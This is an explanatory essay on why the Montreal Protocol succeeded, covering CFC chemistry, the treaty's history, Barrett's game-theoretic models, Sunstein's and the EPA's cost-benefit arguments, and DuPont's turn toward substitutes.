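# Game-theoretic explanations of the Montreal Protocol's success, and whether they carry over to AI

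## The ozone treaty and the games used to describe it

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which the world has almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. Diplomats often cite it as a model for other global problems, and scholars have argued for decades about why nearly every country joined when other treaties could not keep even a few members. Much of that argument uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Whether a similar agreement could work for advanced artificial intelligence depends a good deal on which explanation of the protocol's success is right.

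### The chemicals and the treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. They hardly react with anything near the ground, which is partly why they were useful, and rain does not wash them out. *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), explains that the gases build up in the lower atmosphere, where winds spread them around the globe. Air movements slowly carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and then loses it to a lone oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine can then react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

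Ozone screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere before they destroy ozone, so a tonne released in Japan does the same damage as a tonne released in the United States. The ozone loss is still uneven. It is smallest in the tropics and largest at high latitudes, especially near the poles in late winter and early spring.

The treaty came about in these steps:

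- **1974:** Two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, propose that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in the stratosphere.
- **1978:** The United States bans CFCs as propellants in most spray cans.
- **1985:** Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement with no limits on any chemical. Two months later British scientists report the "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica.
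- **1987:** Governments sign the Montreal Protocol on 16 September. It requires industrialised countries to halve their CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s and to freeze halons, a group of bromine gases used mainly against fires.
- **1990:** The parties, meeting in London, agree to end CFCs altogether by 2000 and to help pay developing countries' costs. The London Amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, according to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*.

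A party is a state that has ratified the treaty (the European Community could join too). A state that has not ratified it is a non-party, even if it has signed. The treaty limits both production and "consumption". The original text, which Britain printed as the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore has a consumption of 70, whether or not anyone there has used the gas yet. Officials weight each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, with CFC-11 at 1 and the strongest halon at 10. They count only chemicals in bulk, so the CFCs inside an imported refrigerator add nothing to the importing country's total.

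Two refinements matter later on. From 1993 an exporter could no longer subtract what it sold to non-parties. And in the current wording, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, "production" leaves out whatever factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. (The Secretariat is the treaty's administrative office.)

Article 5 of the treaty gave easier terms to some developing countries, which are usually called Article 5 countries. To qualify in 1987, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year. It could then meet each limit ten years late, provided it stayed below that level.

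The Protocol was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations, accounting for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, had ratified it by then. The Vienna Convention, which needed twenty ratifications, also had to be in force. The Protocol entered into force on that date. Britain's copy of the text lists the parties that had joined by late 1989, and neither China nor India is among them. The two countries had about a third of the world's people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator.

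Both countries joined in the early 1990s, and there is little doubt about the treaty's results since then. In November 2026, at a meeting of the parties in Kigali, the Ozone Secretariat said that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. Some of these gases last for a century, so they can stay in the air long after they are phased out. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that scientists in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Single years can look worse than the trend. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979, which scientists attributed mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds.

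### Three games

In game theory, a player's payoff is what it gains or loses as a result of all the players' choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that ten identical countries each decide whether to cut CFCs. Each cut is worth 1 unit to every country, including the one that makes it, and costs the country that makes it 4 units. Any one of the ten then faces these payoffs:

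| | No other country cuts | Five others cut | All nine others cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cuts | −3 | 2 | 6 |
| It does not cut | 0 | 5 | 9 |

This is a **prisoner's dilemma**. In every column, a country gets 3 units more by not cutting, so no country cuts and each ends up with 0, although each would have had 6 if all had cut. The 9 in the bottom corner is what a country gets by free riding, which means benefiting from other countries' cuts without making any itself.

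The economist Scott Barrett, whose work recurs throughout the debate about Montreal, uses a general version of this table in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997). If *z* countries cooperate, a country that does not cooperate gets *bz*, and one that does gets *dz* − *c*. The dilemma requires *c* > *d* ≥ *b* > 0, which means that a country gives up more by restraining itself than it gets back from that restraint. In the table, *b* and *d* are 1 and *c* is 4.

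If the ten were companies in one country, they could sign a contract with a fine of more than 3 units for anyone who failed to cut, and a court would collect it. A chapter by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, which works through Barrett's early models, explains why states cannot do the same. An injured state can take another to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the accused to appear or accept the punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that states join it and comply with it because doing so is in their own interest.

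Now change one thing. The countries that cut form a club and refuse to trade with the rest, and an outsider loses 1 unit for every country that shuts it out. (For simplicity the members lose nothing by this.)

| | No other country joins | Five others join | All nine others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| It joins and cuts | −3 | 2 | 6 |
| It stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is a **tipping game**. A country loses by joining first, breaks even by joining fourth, and gains by joining fifth or later. "Nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are both Nash equilibria, and the difficulty is getting from the first to the second. A rule like the Protocol's for entry into force can help, because a country that ratifies early has no obligations until enough others have ratified. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that a treaty can involve both games at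 once. Cutting pollution may still be a prisoner's dilemma, while in deciding whether to join, each country does best to do what the others do once members restrict trade with outsiders.

The last game drops the trade penalty, and a cut costs only half a unit, perhaps because a cheap substitute has come onto the market.

| | No other country cuts | Five others cut | All nine others cut |
|---|---|---|---|
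| It cuts | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| It does not cut | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Here **each country benefits from acting alone**, so it makes cuts regardless of what the others do, and a treaty would only formalize what was going to happen anyway. Real countries differ, and a rich country with a lot of skin cancer to prevent may face these payoffs while a poor one faces the prisoner's dilemma.

Every country cutting is an equilibrium both in the tipping game and in a game where each country benefits from cutting even if no others do. So the fact that every country joined the Montreal Protocol cannot show which game they were in. Telling the two apart requires knowing what countries would have done without the treaty, which is much harder to observe.

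### Why a treaty that everyone joins ought to be weak

Unlike players in a single prisoner's dilemma, states meet repeatedly and can punish a country that defects. Results known as the folk theorems show that if players care enough about the future, threats of retaliation can sustain cooperation among any number of them. Barrett objects that punishment also hurts the countries that impose it, and that this harm grows with their number. After a defection, they would be tempted to agree among themselves not to punish it. He therefore counts a threat as credible only if the punishing countries, as a group, would want to carry it out.

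The first table shows how much this condition rules out. Suppose all ten countries belong to a treaty and threaten to stop cutting if any one of them leaves. If one does leave, the other nine get 5 units each if they keep cutting and 0 if they carry out the threat. They therefore keep cutting, and the deserter's payoff rises from 6 to 9. The threat also fails with six members, because the remaining five would get 1 unit each by continuing to cut. It works with five members, because the remaining four would get nothing from cutting and so have no reason to continue, and the deserter would lose the 1 unit it had. This treaty can therefore keep at most five of the ten countries.

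If the cost of a cut rises from 4 units to 9.5, all ten countries can sustain full cooperation, because if one left, the other nine would lose by continuing to cut. But each country then gains only half a unit from full cooperation, compared with 6 before. Barrett proves that, in his model, the more countries a self-enforcing treaty can hold in full cooperation, the smaller the total gain from cooperating. A treaty among all of the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when, as he puts it, "a global agreement isn't really needed."

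For Barrett, the hard part is getting countries to join a treaty. Some legal scholars hold that states mostly keep their word out of respect for international law, and Barrett accepts this for the sake of argument, but no norm obliges a state to sign in the first place. Assuming that states always comply makes little difference, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left. A threat strong enough to stop countries from leaving will therefore also stop them from cheating.

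In the FAO's version countries choose how much to cut, and the outcome is bleaker still. Each country's payoff is *wQ* − *cq*²/2, where *Q* is the total cut by all countries, *q* is its own cut, *w* is the value to it of each unit cut anywhere, and *c* now sets how steeply costs rise. A country acting alone still does something: it cuts by *w*/*c*. If all *N* countries acted as one, each would cut *N* times as much. Members of a treaty choose the cut that is best for the members jointly, and outsiders look after themselves. For ten countries, with *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, the payoffs come out like this:

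| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country loses nothing by joining, since its payoff is 4,600 either way. A fourth country's payoff would drop from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has three members and achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. With this payoff formula, the treaty has three members no matter how many countries there are, as long as there are at least three.

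Other formulas give different results, ranging from no countries joining to all of them joining. But in these models too, when there are many countries, most sign only if the treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. The models also treat all countries as alike, which Barrett says is unrealistic. The basic versions leave out trade, payments between countries and companies inventing substitutes.

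Barrett himself describes the Montreal Protocol as very close to full cooperation. Nearly every country has joined, and they have cut the controlled chemicals almost to zero. This should not have happened if the ozone problem was the plain prisoner's dilemma in the first table. Either the gains from cooperating were smaller than they look, or something had changed the payoffs. Scholars have offered five main explanations.

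One explanation is that the United States stood to gain so much from a thicker ozone layer that deep cuts were worth making even if it made them alone. Another is that chemical companies, above all the American firm DuPont, could expect to profit from substitutes once governments had restricted the old product. Barrett attributes much of the success to the ban on trade with non-parties, which penalized countries that stayed out and turned the decision to join into a tipping game. For developing countries, many writers point instead to later deadlines and the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties covered the extra costs of compliance. The last explanation is that the limits started modestly and the parties could then tighten them for everyone by a vote, without each country having to ratify again.

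## The view that the United States would have gained by acting alone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States was never in a prisoner's dilemma over ozone. It had so much to lose from a thinner ozone layer, he writes, that the cuts in the Montreal Protocol would have been worth making even if no other country had made them. The United States pushed hardest for the ozone treaty but later rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. Sunstein attributes this to prominent analyses that showed Americans gaining a great deal from the first treaty and losing from the second. He draws heavily on Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*.

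### The EPA's estimates

Sunstein's figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to set out the costs and benefits of the rules that would bring the protocol into American law. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared a future without controls with one in which other countries took part in the treaty and one in which the United States made the same cuts alone. These are the benefits and costs to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

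| | No controls | Treaty | United States alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 0 | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from avoided skin cancer deaths. The analysts assumed that CFC use would grow until 2050 and then level off. From this they estimated the loss of ozone, the increase in ultraviolet light reaching the ground, and the additional skin cancers that would result. Without controls, they expected about 3.7 million extra deaths among Americans born before 2075. They assumed that nobody lives past 90, so the last of these deaths would come by 2165. Sunstein mentions more than five million deaths by that year, but the totals in the table count only people born before 2075. At $3 million per life, the avoided deaths account for $3,440 billion of the treaty's $3,575 billion in benefits. Crops, fish, plastics and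 harbours together add $58 billion.

The result also depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. The EPA used a low rate of 2% a year, so a dollar of benefit in 2075 counts as about 17 cents in 1985. At 6% it would count as about half a cent, but even at that rate the EPA found that the deaths the treaty would prevent were worth about twelve times the treaty's cost. The cost estimate is less certain because it depends on industry adapting quickly. If industry adapted more slowly, the cost would rise from $21 billion to $40 billion, which is still small compared with benefits in the trillions.

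The EPA published the analysis in August 1988, four months after President Reagan signed the instrument of ratification, and included the case of the United States acting alone "for comparison purposes only". The table is therefore evidence about what the United States stood to gain, but it cannot have persuaded the government to sign.

Sunstein also gives projections of how much of the ozone layer would disappear in each case, which he takes from Barrett's book:

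| Projected ozone loss | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Treaty | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The United States would have delayed ozone depletion by acting alone, but only the treaty would have protected the ozone layer. The United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, but its share had fallen to 27% by 1987, and other countries were catching up. At the growth rates the EPA assumed, CFC use in China and India would have risen fivefold between 1986 and 2000.

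Acting alone could be worth $1,373 billion, even though it would leave the ozone layer in almost the same state by 2100, because the delay would span much of the lifetime of people born before 2075, the group the table covers. Discounting also gives the earlier decades more weight. For Americans born after 2075, the EPA estimated health benefits up to 2165 at $680 billion under the treaty but only $53 billion if the United States acted alone.

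### Would free riding have paid?

The estimates show that cutting alone was better for the United States than nobody cutting. This is only half of what Sunstein's argument needs. The United States might still have done best by letting everyone else cut while it carried on as before. Written as a game, the EPA's figures leave one entry blank:

| Net benefit to the United States ($ billion) | Others do not cut | Others cut |
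|---|---|---|
| It cuts | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| It does not cut | 0 | ? |

By free riding, the United States would have saved $21 billion but lost the benefit its own cuts added to those of other countries. Free riding would therefore have paid only if that added benefit was worth less than $21 billion. On their own, American cuts were worth $1,373 billion, so their value would have had to fall to about 1.5% of that (21 divided by 1,373) once other countries also made cuts. This would have required the other countries to deliver more than 99% of the treaty's benefits to Americans without American help.

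Some fall is plausible, because a further cut may matter less once the ozone layer is in better shape. But a fall of more than 98% is hard to believe for a country with over a quarter of world use. Another of the EPA's cases supports this doubt. In it, all countries keep to the protocol, but the United States cuts CFCs by 80% from 1986 levels instead of the required 50%. The extra cut adds $14 billion in benefits and $3 billion in costs. So even the last and least urgent American cuts, made while everyone else was already cutting, would have returned almost five times their cost.

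The cuts that a free rider would have skipped were much larger than that extra cut. At the EPA's growth rates, American CFC use without controls would have reached about five times its 1987 level by 2050, whereas the treaty held it to half the 1986 level. That gap is about fifteen times the size of the extra cut. As a crude estimate, if a tonne in the gap was worth only as much as a tonne in the extra cut, closing the gap was worth roughly $200 billion, about ten times the $21 billion it would have cost.

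On these numbers, the United States did best by cutting CFCs regardless of what other countries did, as in the last of the three games described earlier. However, the EPA put the cost at $21 billion whether or not other countries joined. It counted the extra resources Americans would need to produce the same goods with fewer CFCs, but not the sales American companies might lose to foreign rivals who could still use CFCs freely. If production had moved abroad, American cuts would also have protected less ozone.

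### Why a treaty was still worth having

Sunstein asks why anyone needed an agreement if cutting alone was worthwhile. His main answer is that the United States gained much more when other countries cut too. In the table, the net benefit to Americans rises from $1,352 billion to $3,554 billion when other countries join. Their cuts were thus worth $2.2 trillion to the United States, about a hundred times what its own cuts would cost. A government with that much at stake has good reason to press others to join, and to pay some of them if necessary.

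Sunstein thinks many countries besides the United States would have made large cuts only if they expected others to do the same. European governments came to the negotiations wanting a freeze. Developing countries did not think cuts were worthwhile without payment, and he suggests that governments of mostly dark-skinned populations may have worried less about skin cancer. He adds that joining a treaty let governments show their own citizens and other states that they meant to act, and that the negotiations spread information about the danger and the substitutes.

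Sunstein nevertheless concludes that there was "no incentive to defect". That may be right for the United States, but it is harder to accept for countries that would cut only if others did, or only if someone paid them. The first group seem to have been in a tipping game, and the second may well have been in a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein's argument explains why the treaty had such a determined sponsor, but not why nearly 200 other parties joined.

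Sunstein connects the American role to an older idea in political science, that a dominant state, or "hegemon", may supply a public good by itself. A public good, such as a stable financial system or an intact ozone layer, benefits everyone, and nobody can be excluded from it. A very large country may benefit enough to bear the whole cost and let the others free ride. The 1978 ban on most CFC spray cans is an example, since it cut American aerosol production by nearly 95% and protected people everywhere. The projections for 2100 show that the United States could not have preserved the ozone layer alone, but it could lead other countries. When it began to support international controls in 1983, it asked them to give up CFCs in aerosols, as it had already done, so Americans stood to gain further benefits at almost no further cost.

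### Did anyone act on the numbers?

Even when an action is in a country's interest, the country may take it for other reasons. Several critics doubt that costs and benefits explain what governments do, although some of them write mainly about climate change.

In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer who had worked in the US government during the Kyoto years, objects to cost-benefit analysis itself. He argues that nobody can put a meaningful price on damaged ecosystems or on fairness between generations, and that choosing a discount rate is especially hard over such long periods. The EPA faced the same problems when it valued deaths a century away. For ozone, though, the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. If the discount rate were raised to 6%, the treaty's benefits would still be about twelve times its costs. If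 the benefits of acting alone shrank in the same proportion, they would still be between four and five times the costs. Magraw himself says that the uncertainty about ozone "pales in comparison" with that about climate.

His other objection is harder to dismiss. In his experience, the American government's policy comes out of bargaining between agencies, each of which takes positions based on its mandate, values and legal constraints. He notes that the Clean Air Act even forbids the EPA to decide on the basis of costs and benefits. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, then economists at the Congressional Budget Office, take a milder view in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008). They agree with Sunstein that perceived domestic costs and benefits are important in deciding whether a country joins an agreement. Sunstein's argument strictly requires only this, since he does not claim that every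 official worked from a formal calculation.

Reiner Grundmann, who studies science and technology policy, denies in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012) that the calculation was decisive even for ozone. He credits a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA, NOAA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme. In his account, they pushed through strong controls despite resistance from the White House, and the treaty owed little to Reagan's support. Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on the American negotiator Richard Benedick. Sunstein quotes his remark that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers was "a major break" in the dispute within the government, while Grundmann points to his detailed account of how the coalition formed and how its opponents' tactics backfired.

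The papers for a cabinet-level meeting, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), help to settle this. The economic advisers told the meeting that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would bring benefits about a hundred times its costs. It would prevent some 993,000 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075, and cost no more than $13 billion. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed justified to them, though with a smaller return. They recommended that the United States keep negotiating along the lines of the emerging protocol.

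But by then the American position was six months old. The State Department had set it out on 28 November 1986, and it already called for a freeze followed by reductions of up to 95%. The meeting took place because several cabinet agencies wanted the position reviewed. The Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office, warned that it was "quite late for a reversal". The economists' study therefore cannot have produced the American position, though it probably helped officials defend it. Stephen DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) gives the economics more weight, finding that economic arguments played a significant part in the decision to lead and that officials knew they were also making an ethical choice. Once they agreed to treat future generations on equal terms with their own, any reasonable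 comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

The Reagan Library's file also shows what officials thought would happen without a treaty. An environmental group had sued the EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to issue a proposal by 1 December 1987 on whether to regulate CFCs further under the Clean Air Act. The Act set a low threshold for action, so the United States might have had to make cuts whatever other countries did. This supports Sunstein's claim that it would have acted alone, but the reason would have been a statute and a lawsuit. The officials did not find that prospect attractive. Their background paper described American action alone as ineffective in protecting the ozone layer, and said an important aim of the treaty was to avoid putting American industry at a disadvantage.

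### Where the interests came from

The political scientist Peter Haas raises a different difficulty in a 1992 article on the banning of CFCs. He emphasises the role of an "epistemic community", which *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) defines as an international network of specialists who agree on what causes a problem and what to do about it. On this view, a government does not start out knowing its payoffs. It learns from scientists what it stands to lose, and those whom ministers listen to help decide what the national interest is.

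The evidence available in May 1987 gives this account some support. According to the White House background paper, ground instruments in use since 1960 showed no trend in ozone. Satellites and a smaller set of ground stations did show a decline, but nobody was sure why. Scientists had not yet established the cause of the Antarctic hole, and measured ozone at high altitudes exceeded what the models predicted by as much as 30 to 50%. Almost all of the benefit the economists calculated for the United States therefore rested on projections, and it would have been close to zero without trust in the scientists who made them.

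Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept much of this in *National Self-interest* (2002), a later summary of their work. They write that being vulnerable may not move a government to act until science has made it aware of the risk. But they point out that a shared scientific understanding cannot by itself explain why states' policies still differ. British and American officials could read the same research on ozone, and for years they drew opposite conclusions.

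The two authors' own explanation combines vulnerability with the cost of cutting pollution, which they call abatement cost and measure as a share of national income. For ozone they used skin-cancer rates as a sign of vulnerability. Sorting countries into high and low on each count gives four groups:

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
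| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict rules, draggers resist them, and the other two groups fall in between. A country can also change groups, for instance when a new technology makes cuts cheaper. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that these predictions largely held for ozone, and less well for acid rain. West Germany and the United States were exceptions on ozone. The scheme classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as only an intermediate, yet both supported large reductions by the end of the negotiations. If American abatement costs were high by this measure, US support depended even more on how much harm the country expected to avoid.

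### Why Britain resisted

Britain was among the leading opponents of controls. With France and Italy, it urged the European Community to wait for better science, and European officials accused the Americans of scaremongering. Sunstein attributes Britain's opposition to what controls would cost it. CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign currency, and the government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. Britain had also not banned CFCs in spray cans, so the American proposal to ban them everywhere would have cost British companies a great deal and American companies almost nothing.

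In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme this makes Britain a dragger, or an intermediate if its people faced a high risk of skin cancer. Both categories are for countries with high costs, but the first cuts should have been cheap for the British economy as a whole. Spray cans were the easiest place to give up CFCs, because substitutes already existed and the American ban had cost little. The White House background paper listed this ban as a reason why further cuts would be harder for the United States than for countries that still used CFCs in spray cans. The large losses would have fallen on ICI and the companies it supplied.

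In *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a comment on a related paper of Sunstein's, the law professor Jonathan Adler argues that national policy often follows the wishes of groups with a lot to gain or lose, even when another policy would be better for the country as a whole. He cites trade policy, where governments regularly adopt measures that cost their citizens more than they bring in. Britain's early position on CFCs looks like a case of this. The scheme predicts that position correctly only if "abatement cost" means the cost to a company the government listened to. The American case is a weaker test of Adler's point because total national costs and benefits favored international limits, and by 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, supported them too.

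National interest does not explain Britain's signature very well either. Grundmann writes that Britain remained a hardliner until after Montreal, and that its partners in the European Community outmanoeuvred it. He traces the Community's change of course to the German Greens' first entry into parliament, and Britain's later acceptance to Margaret Thatcher's new interest in the environment. Sunstein puts more weight on ICI, which by 1990 had come to see commercial opportunities in CFC substitutes. That year the European Community was asking for a firm timetable to phase out CFCs.

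## The view that DuPont's interest in substitutes opened the way

DuPont had changed its mind before ICI did. In September 1986, a year before the treaty, it broke with the rest of the industry and supported worldwide limits on its own product. Many writers see this as the turning point. They argue that DuPont stood to do better business under a treaty, so governments no longer had to overcome its opposition.

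Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, make the most detailed case for this view, with help from DuPont officials. They think profit was one cause, but that the treaty also needed public alarm about the ozone hole and the threat of regulation in the United States.

### From denial to support

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. After the two Irvine chemists published their theory in 1974, DuPont joined other producers in paying for academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A hostile Greenpeace briefing, *Du Pont*, quotes a newspaper advertisement of June 1975 in which the company promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It also quotes DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in a trade magazine about two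 weeks later.

Some customers began giving up CFCs before the law required it. Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other large companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The American aerosol ban then left factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for over a decade. European producers could still sell CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban.

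According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. Its scientists found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. When the EPA proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped set up an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them. New controls soon became less likely, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, from the 10–15% that scientists had previously expected, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

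The Antarctic ozone hole revived the issue in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began modelling what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise. That September, DuPont issued a statement supporting an international protocol to limit emissions, while maintaining that current emissions posed no immediate danger. It also restarted its research on substitutes that year. *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986), published in the newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News that December, put the company's share of world CFC production at 20 to 25%.

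### Why a global ban could pay when a national one would not

By then CFCs were a poor business. DuPont had to give its big customers large discounts, and Falkner notes that CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987. Few companies could supply substitutes, which were harder to make and required plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. At five times the price, a producer could keep its revenue while selling a fifth of the tonnage, and with fewer competitors it could also expect higher margins.

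No refrigerator maker would pay such prices while it could legally buy CFCs. Once its competitors also had to switch, it would have much less reason to object, because refrigerant was a very small part of its costs. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs, a tenfold increase in the price of refrigerant adds less than 2% to its cost.

Some invented figures show why a producer might fight a national ban and welcome a global one. Suppose a company makes all its CFCs at home and sells 200 million kilograms a year at a profit of 10 cents per kilogram, or $20 million in total. A substitute would bring in $1 per kilogram above the cost of making it, but research and new plants would cost $60 million a year however much the company sold. Under a global ban it could sell 100 million kilograms of the substitute. Under a ban at home only, it could sell 40 million, partly because its customers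 would lose business to foreign companies that still used cheap CFCs. Its annual profits would be as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | No ban | Ban at home only | Global ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sticks to CFCs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| It develops the substitute | −40 | −20 | 40 |

Without a ban on CFCs, nobody buys substitutes for them, so a company that develops one loses money. If only its home country bans CFCs, its best option is to leave the business. A global ban would double its current profit. The company would therefore lobby for a global treaty but against a domestic ban. A smaller rival that could not afford the research would lose from either ban.

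The result depends on how much of the substitute the company can sell. If it could sell only 70 million kilograms under a global ban, it would earn $10 million, which is less than with no ban but more than under a ban at home. It would then support a treaty only if it expected its own government to impose a ban anyway.

A limit short of a ban can also raise profits, because prices rise when demand grows and supply cannot. In the example, charging an extra 10 cents per kilogram on the same CFC sales would double the company's profit without any new plants. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont executives came to recognise this. The article quotes DuPont manager Michael Parr as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Congress later took back some of the gain with a windfall profits tax.

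Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, argue that regulation tends to last when the regulated companies benefit and the costs are spread thinly over many others. They call this situation "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler. In an "Olsonian" situation, named after Mancur Olson, a few companies bear the costs and the benefits are spread over everyone, so the losers organise and the rules are unstable. Paying the losers can make an Olsonian situation more like a Stiglerian one. CFC producers with good substitutes were close to the Stiglerian case, but producers without them were not.

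### What moved DuPont

DuPont may have wanted a treaty for the profits, or it may have supported one because it expected something worse. The company's own explanation was that it followed the science. Each of these readings implies a different pattern of behaviour:

| Reading | What one would expect DuPont to have done |
|---|---|
| Planned commercial strategy | Kept developing substitutes, then pressed for a global ban once it had a lead |
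| Defence against regulation and bad publicity | Returned to substitutes when controls looked likely, and preferred a moderate treaty to a strict American law |
| Late conversion by the science | Resisted until the evidence changed, then moved quickly |

Some evidence suggests that DuPont had a commercial plan. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* notes that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In 1988 the head of its Freon division, which made CFCs, spoke of "a billion-pound market". The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* argues that DuPont encouraged new regulations because they raised its rivals' costs.

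But DuPont stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, just after patenting a promising one, and a company planning to profit from a ban would be unlikely to do that. Its research spending followed the threat of regulation. Spending was high in the late 1970s, fell away when the threat receded, resumed in 1986, and reached over $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. The remark about a billion-pound market came after the treaty, so it is weak evidence of what managers were thinking in 1986.

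The Greenpeace briefing quotes a different commercial explanation from Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme. He said the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. The dates support that claim, because chemists discovered CFCs in the 1920s and American patents then lasted 17 years. The expiry of the original patents can help explain why CFCs earned so little, but not why DuPont changed its policy in 1986.

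The defensive reading fits the events of that year better. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the director of the Alliance, Kevin Fay, thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. The lawsuit against the EPA, with its deadline of December 1987, gave them good reason to think so. DuPont also knew from the aerosol ban what it could lose when only some countries acted. In its 1986 statement, it mentioned "significant trade and economic equity questions" and said that only international cooperation would work. Its later support for the protocol depended on assurances from American officials that the terms would not favour European producers.

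DuPont also wanted a slower transition than the EPA did, over 20 to 30 years rather than ten. This is consistent with DuPont trying to soften regulation it could not avoid, but a slow transition would also have let it sell CFCs for longer while it prepared substitutes.

The case that DuPont changed its position late rests on events in early 1988. In February three senators asked the company to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists led by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. A company official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. When Joseph Glas,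 who ran the Freon division, told his family about the decision, his children replied, "Dad, that's fantastic". *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) retells the story from the New York Times.

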